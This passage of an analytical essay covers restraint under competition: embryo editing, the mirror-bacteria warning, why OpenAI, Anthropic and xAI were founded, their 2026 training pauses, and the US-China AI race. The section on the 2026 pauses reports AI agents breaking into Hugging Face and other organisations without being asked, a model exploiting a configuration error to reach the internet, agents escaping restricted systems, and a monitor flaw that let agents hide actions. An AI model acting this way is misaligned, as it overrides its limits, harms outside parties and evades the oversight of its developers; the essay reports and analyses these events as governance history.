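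People cite foreign clinics more often as a reason for caution than as a reason to race. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises governments and companies, fears that people will travel to countries with loose rules. American companies could also take the work abroad themselves, which weakens any argument that they should offer editing before careless foreign clinics do. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that relies on other press reports, says Preventive has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials.

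American law blocks such a trial because it would need the FDA's permission, and Congress has for years prohibited the agency from considering applications that involve edited embryos. Britain also prohibits implanting them. But private laboratories in much of the United States can legally edit embryos that won't be implanted, so companies can do most of the scientific work while they lobby to change the law.

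### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed building blocks to make DNA. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would take the opposite form. Evolution works in small steps, so it could not reverse all of an ordinary bacterium's molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build a mirror bacterium.

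Mirror molecules on their own are useful and fairly safe. Enzymes have to fit the molecules they act on, so they break down mirror molecules poorly, and a mirror drug could therefore last longer in the body. People can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it, and a company once patented it as a sweetener.

The same properties might make a living mirror bacterium dangerous, according to *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The immune system recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. It also cuts up foreign proteins and uses the pieces to start a stronger response, including antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead survive and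 multiply, potentially in people, animals and plants.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Most natural antibiotics might not work either. Mirror bacteria would have less food available, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the common bacterium *E. coli* can grow on these alone, so a mirror version should be able to as well.

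This would be a replicator that could live off natural resources, the kind of machine Freitas wanted to keep out of laboratories. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a synthetic nutrient, like Drexler's "vitamin", but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, and another laboratory could deliberately remove the dependence. Adamala and colleagues think mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

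### The warning and the response

Unusually, the 38 researchers who signed the warning included two Nobel laureates and several scientists who had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. Kate Adamala, its first author, had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the researchers had been sceptical of the danger at first, but the group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

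The group had time to act, since it thought that mirror life was at least a decade away and would take large investments. Writing for Think Global Health, two of its members gave a range of 10 to 30 years. The group also would give up little by not making a mirror cell, because researchers can make useful mirror molecules chemically without one. It wanted that research to continue, but asked for limits on work aimed at a mirror bacterium and on two steps close to it, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins.

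Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes the emerging scientific consensus as a rare opportunity to prevent mirror life altogether. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended international guardrails well before anyone could make mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

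In July, the United States prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Like Nixon's decision on biological weapons, the policy does not depend on what other countries do. But it leaves a large gap because it does not ban privately funded work. A laboratory that takes no federal money would lose little by ignoring the policy, except perhaps its chance of getting such money later. Closing the gap would require further legislation.

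Some of the predictions may be wrong. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and The Straits Times article, written by organisers of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, points out that nobody could confirm the worst predictions without making one. British government scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. Scientists also disagree about how early in the research to set a limit, since much of the work that might lead to a mirror cell has other uses. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported an artificial cell of normal handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The 2024 recommendations allow such research, but it develops methods that someone could use to build a mirror cell. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company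 Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to build one.

### Renouncing mirror life even if a rival does not

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject the race argument. They say the United States should commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of pursuing it. They recommend working with China early, and warn that an agreement among American allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. They also consider secrecy destabilising because, as is usually the case in a security dilemma, a rival cannot tell what a secret laboratory is for.

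Matching a rival's mirror-bacteria programme would make little sense. Suppose, for illustration, that each programme has a 10 per cent chance of a release that harms everyone. If a second country starts a programme to keep up with the first, the chance of at least one release rises from 10 to 19 per cent, and the second country is no safer from the first country's bacteria. In the terms of the earlier games, a country does worse when both build than when it alone refrains, so suspecting that a rival is building is no reason to build.

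Adamala and colleagues argue that scientists could work on defences against mirror bacteria without building any, by studying how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules and developing ways to detect the bacteria. This makes a promise not to build them easier to define than the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows countries to keep dangerous germs for protective purposes. Inspectors could treat any living mirror bacterium as a violation without having to establish its purpose.

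Finding it would still be difficult. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early warning signs. They also accept that some scientists or governments might go ahead because they did not believe the warnings about mirror bacteria, or thought they could control the risks or even use the bacteria as a weapon. Such a government would see an advantage in being the only one to build them. Sharing evidence of the danger with potential rivals is therefore more useful for mirror bacteria than for a missile, because convincing a rival of a missile's power might only increase the rival's interest.

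### Why people held back

Cloning and embryo editing have little strategic value, which helps explain the restraint in using them. Even if Grace is right that they would make a country more competitive, the benefits would come slowly. A cloned or edited child would take about twenty years to become a scientist or soldier, so a rival would have plenty of time to respond. Intelligence also depends on thousands of genetic differences, most with tiny effects, and nobody knows how to change enough of them safely. A country could not expect a decisive military advantage from starting a year early, whereas Gubrud thought an hour might matter with assemblers.

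Human cloning and embryo editing also put a particular child at risk, and ordinary medical law already protects patients from reckless doctors. China was able to prosecute He Jiankui before it had a specific law against implanting edited embryos. Mirror bacteria would have no single victim for the law to protect, and the strongest motive for restraint is that the people who made them could die too.

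Moral opposition to cloned babies was unusually broad, uniting religious conservatives who opposed any research on embryos with liberal scientists who wanted that research to continue. This made national bans easy to support, but the disagreement over embryo research caused the UN treaty to fail. Objections to mirror life are mostly about safety, so they have caused less division. They could also disappear if new evidence suggested that the bacteria were harmless.

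Scarce expertise mattered most where the work was hardest. Few laboratories could have cloned a monkey in 2018, and nobody can yet make a mirror cell. But CRISPR is cheap, and thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics have between them the skills to edit embryos. That probably helps explain why one scientist went ahead with embryo editing when others held back. He did not need a government programme, and the summit had no way to enforce its statement.

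Agreement among scientists may therefore work better when it comes early and includes most of those who could do the work. The mirror life signatories included researchers in China, the United States and Europe, and some were among those best able to build such organisms. Their agreement could still fail as more laboratories learn how to do so.

### Were these technologies ever tempting?

A sceptic could say that none of this required much restraint, because cloning people was inefficient and useful to almost nobody, editing embryos was dangerous and often unnecessary, and nobody could make mirror bacteria. If so, these cases tell us very little about whether people would turn down a technology that would bring its owner great wealth or military power.

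This objection is largely right about cloning. To count as a resisted temptation under AI Impacts' test, a technology must offer a large expected gain, and a cloned baby offered one only to a few infertile couples, grieving parents and publicity seekers. But technical difficulty explains less than it seems to, because the cloning of monkeys showed that determined researchers could improve the method, and scientists learned to make cloned human embryos for research. Bans and disapproval probably discouraged researchers from making the many attempts on women that producing a child would have required.

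Embryo editing is a better test because the technique has been available for years and some parents want it badly. Nobody else is known to have produced an edited child in the eight years since He's announcement, so one defection did not make the others abandon their restraint. This counts against the claim that someone will always use a technology as soon as it becomes possible. It is much weaker evidence about rivalry between states, because no state thought another country's edited children would endanger it.

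Mirror bacteria would be dangerous enough to matter to states, but so far the scientists have given up only something they could not yet build and had good substitutes for. Refraining will be harder once a laboratory could make a mirror cell within a year or two, especially if some government believes it could control one.

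## AI companies founded because others were building AI

Advanced AI is much more tempting to develop than human cloning, because a company or country that led in it could become very rich and powerful. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all thought AI could be catastrophic, but gave the fact that others were building it as a reason to build it themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for days or weeks without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Those pauses partly test the claim that no developer can slow down unless its rivals do.

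### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes a longer extract, in which Altman proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. They would get start-up-like pay, and a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world.

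This time the rival did exist. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. But Altman did not explain in his email why Google would be a worse owner than anyone else.

In a February 2016 email listed by Internal Tech Emails, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", referring to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, shared the fear of a dictatorship and told Musk it was also a reason not to give him control of OpenAI. A second developer makes a monopoly less likely, but it doesn't make an uncontrollable AI any safer, and it may leave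 both developers less time to be careful.

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that did not need to make a financial return. It argued in its founding statement that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important for a leading research institution to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. A month earlier, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman had described planned bylaws that would require board approval to release, though not to build, any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

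OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, warning that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone with the preferences of a stag hunt ought to make this promise, since it gives up a chance of winning to avoid a race. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether the other project was safe enough, and two rivals could easily each think they were the safer one. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause.

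Competing with Google also took a lot of money. OpenAI (2024) says Musk wanted to announce an initial commitment of $1 billion, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. Musk proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he called Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and thought even that would probably fail. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, and the next year OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted a large investment from Microsoft.

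These emails are selective, because each side in the lawsuit wanted to publish the ones that helped its case. But the founders wrote them years before the dispute, so they are good evidence that the fear of Google was sincere. They are less useful for telling whether the founders were motivated by safety or profit, because building a counterweight to Google would have taken billions of dollars either way.

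### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that he thought how dangerous AI would be depended on how people built it. He also thought a careful company could develop safety methods that others would adopt, attract talented people and press its competitors to match its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

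Anthropic's main case for existing is different from the race argument. It depends on rivals copying Anthropic, which they could do without losing to it. But in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also makes the usual argument that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He is conceding that the fourth premise of the race argument, that our building the technology does not add to the danger, is at least partly false for his own company. He thinks the better practices are worth the acceleration. As part of his evidence, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become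 much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that the company had told investors that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. That prediction would attract investors whether or not they cared about safety.

By 2023, Musk wanted to counter OpenAI, which he had helped start eight years earlier as a counterweight to Google. In March of that year, about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. When he launched xAI in July, he said he would have preferred a pause but did not think one was realistic. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as racing each other to build a superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual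 work, while agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity.

### Did the new companies make AI safer or just faster?

Google had built powerful language models before 2023 but had held them back, partly because of ethical concerns. OpenAI, which was founded so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft then invested another $10 billion in OpenAI. This competition gave Google a reason to move faster, and it hurriedly released its own chatbot, Bard.

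Anthropic's early restraint did little to prevent this. The company says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to the public only after ChatGPT had appeared, when it thought the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. By early 2025 it was rushing out a new model to keep up with competitors who were doing the same. It is hard to argue that the new companies had no effect on the pace of AI development, but nobody can say how many years they took off it, since Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually without OpenAI.

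Some evidence also supports the Race to the Top. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. Governments were also asking for such policies, so their spread cannot be attributed to Anthropic alone.

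In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a reasonable argument, since pausing while a less careful company catches up may not make anyone safer. But a pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, which is when the new version no longer applies. If competitors adopted the same policy, each could cite the others' closeness as a reason not to pause.

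### A letter from the employees

A few months later, Anthropic started asking for a collective way to slow down. Quartz reported that in June 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says they suggested missile treaties as a loose model but gave few specifics. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

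On 28 July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 soon afterwards. The signatories included Amodei, Clark, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories were asking for preparations and not for anyone to slow down yet, so the letter was easy for a chief executive to sign.

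The US government was already delaying some models for its own reasons. According to Fortune, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to restrict another's release. These delays affected access to finished models but did not require the companies to stop training new ones.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress might have to slow, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training.

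### The pauses of 2026

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 18 August Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic described pauses of its own at the end of August.

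OpenAI paused model training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's longest delay began in November, and Amodei says no incident prompted it.

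| Company and time | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

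During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI says it fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

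A company has reason to pause like this even without an agreement, because it gains from fixing systems that might otherwise attack its customers or get it sued. It might not stop for a danger that fell mostly on other people. Anthropic's November delay is a better test of whether a company would, because Anthropic was not responding to a scandal.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

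He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. By 2026, the available models were a "gold mine" for such research. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Days earlier, Pachocki had similarly written that he doubted any company could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

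Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check how it trained its models and whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that this might need exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
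3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while guarding against secret cheating.

The first step addresses verification, which governments never managed to establish for biological weapons. Evaluators inside a company can read its records and talk to its staff, while an outsider looking at a data centre would struggle to tell what the computers were training.

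But Amodei did not want the slowdown to let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of AI models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) observes that the American lead therefore limits how much democratic countries could slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models might not bring military dominance, and if AI did become that powerful, the United States might not control it either.

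Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

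Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei might be sincere but noted that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company in the lead has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together, since that would preserve its lead, but much less reason to delay only its own models.

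### Anthropic waits and OpenAI asks for limits

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also recently paused the general release of its most advanced new models, and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

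Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly inadequate, and asked readers to suppose that self-improving AI needed only six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 days would add about a year, and six of 90 days about a year and a half.

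The embedded evaluators had started work by then, though Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought neither company had given them the full access it had promised, partly because both had trade secrets to protect. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Someone who was building AI only because of rivals would have no objection to such a pause. Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because he thought AI could be built safely and would bring great benefits.

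OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman argue that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Altman's 2015 email had treated AI as something one organisation would build first. By 2026 OpenAI wanted many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

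Under the shared standards proposed in the statement, companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each new level of capability. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The article also reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that it wants every leading company to promise the same.

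### What stopping alone cost

OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but has not said by how much. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies. A company could therefore pause for this long a few times before Chinese companies caught up, but perhaps only once or twice before an American competitor did.

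Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for waiting. It had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. But one morning's trading is poor evidence, because many other things can affect the price of newly listed shares.

It is also unclear whether any rival moved ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Google must have trained at least the first of them before Anthropic's delay began, so these releases do not show that Google took advantage of the delay. Any effect would appear in models released in 2027. By early December Anthropic had not resumed pretraining, and no other leading company had publicly matched its delay.

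## The United States, China and the AI race

American AI companies often say they cannot slow down for long because of China. They have a better case than the builders of the atomic bomb had in 1944, because Chinese companies really are developing advanced AI, and are probably less than a year behind. It is much less clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. The two governments held formal talks on AI in 2024 and opened a new dialogue in September 2026, but neither has publicly offered to slow down if the other does.

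### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in his widely read 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and thought they might then make a decade of progress in a year. A country that reached this point first could turn a small lead into a large one.

Suppose two countries progress at the same rate, with one six months ahead, until their AI systems become good enough to make research ten times faster. The leader works at the faster rate for six months before the follower does, and by then it is ahead by five years of progress at the old rate. In general, if research speeds up by a factor of *s*, a lead of *L* years grows to *sL* years of progress at the old rate.

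But the follower is still only six months behind on the calendar. If it can take the same path, it will have the leader's present abilities in another six months. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that time to stop the follower, or if the follower lacks something essential, such as chips. Gubrud similarly thought that assemblers would tempt the leader to use its advantage before losing it.

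Aschenbrenner thought the advantage would be military as well as economic. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of two or three decades defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign. For a six-month lead in AI to equal 20 years of progress, progress would have to become 40 times faster. Someone would still have to turn the better AI into weapons, though Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to speed up weapons research too.

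He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power, since AI police and soldiers would obey orders that people might refuse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and he wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of American computing and electricity to keep the United States ahead. He thought a comfortable lead would also give the country time to be careful. These arguments assume that whoever builds superintelligence can control it.

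In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued instead that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, criticises the plan as part of a strategy for a decisive race to AGI. But a country could have the largest ecosystem by selling cheap, adequate AI to everyone, without building AGI.

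In a November 2026 interview described in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is false, because American models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The second is more plausible, because a company with a better model can find and fix software flaws before an attacker with a weaker one finds them.

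President Trump put the case more simply at a press conference the same day, saying that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general. This is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma thinks, and such a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, so China's programme cannot be the whole reason for the American one.

### What is China trying to build?

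In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally.

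Some Chinese companies also say they want to build AGI. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Aschenbrenner thought this development would make a lead decisive. Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety work, including research on how AI models make decisions.

Chinese policy, however, strongly emphasizes getting people to use AI. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Cipher Brief article argues that China prefers models that are good enough and competes on price, quantity and speed to market. By its figures, Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 700 million downloads, and China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots.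 *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon.

How Chinese AI companies make money is weaker evidence about their aims. The Cipher Brief article argues that the industry is commercial and not a centrally planned threat, noting that Zhipu AI earns over 60 per cent of its revenue from helping other businesses use AI. But Zhipu is another name for Z.AI, the company working on self-improving systems. A company can sell ordinary software to pay for a much more ambitious project, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

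China may also emphasise applications because it lacks the chips for more ambitious work. American analysts had the same difficulty judging Soviet intentions in 1961, when the Soviet Union had few missiles but might have been waiting for a better design. If China obtained many more advanced chips and still focused mostly on applications, that would be much stronger evidence that its leaders do not see AGI as a race to win.

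China's national internet regulator warned in the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. But Mint reports that some engineers at the leading Chinese laboratories regard this as a distant concern because their own models are not yet powerful enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the newspaper that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because they are further ahead.

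American progress has also pushed China to move faster. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, the Chinese government was alarmed and urged domestic companies to match it. In August Z.AI claimed to have done so. This counts against the fourth premise of the race argument, that building the technology ourselves does not make the rival build it. It also suggests that China would have fewer American advances to match if the United States slowed down, although it would probably keep going until it had caught up.

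China is a real competitor, and some of its companies want to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that its government has started a crash programme to build superintelligence before the United States does. The government could be hiding one, though it would need a great many chips, which are harder to hide than a few fermenters for making biological weapons.

### Money, chips and the size of the lead

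China is a real rival to the United States in AI, but it is not making a comparable effort. The Cipher Brief article puts American technology companies' planned AI investment at over $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. It later said it would spend more, and other Chinese companies are also investing, but the difference is still very large.

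American export controls have kept the most advanced chips from China since October 2022. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence in November 2026 was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. Bessent said few had ordered it because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

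The controls therefore slow China down while giving it another reason to become self-sufficient. Trump, who wanted to sell China only older chips, said on 20 November that if the United States would not sell chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In July Xi had complained about countries that put their own security above that of others, an indirect criticism of the controls. Each government can sincerely see its own policy as defensive, as in any security dilemma.

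Estimates of the American lead vary. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models on many tests, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023.

| Date | Source | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, and between 4 and 14 months at different times |
| April 2026 | The Cipher Brief | 2 to 3 months |
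| September 2026 | Chinese researchers, in Mint | Months or more |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The Cipher Brief article gives no source for its low figure, and Amodei runs a company that wants tighter chip controls. Epoch has the clearest method, but its estimate is an average over several years and may not describe the gap at the end of 2026. Comparisons of released models can also understate the American lead, because American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them. A lead of about six months seems a reasonable guess.

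Such a lead may not help the armed forces much. According to the same Cipher Brief article, the Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. If the United States is seven months ahead, a Chinese company could match a new American model before American forces were allowed to use it. Buying AI faster might therefore improve American defences more than training it faster. A sudden breakthrough in AI that improves itself would be an exception, because it might give its owner something far more valuable than a slightly better model.

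### How companies used the race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, and three colleagues studied how technology companies used the idea of a race with China in their lobbying, and one of the colleagues describes their findings in the Transformer article. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they asked for a larger military AI budget. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

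The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and mainly buys shares in the energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit from the expansion he recommended.

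People have used the race to justify policies as different as chip export restrictions under President Biden and deregulation under Trump. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

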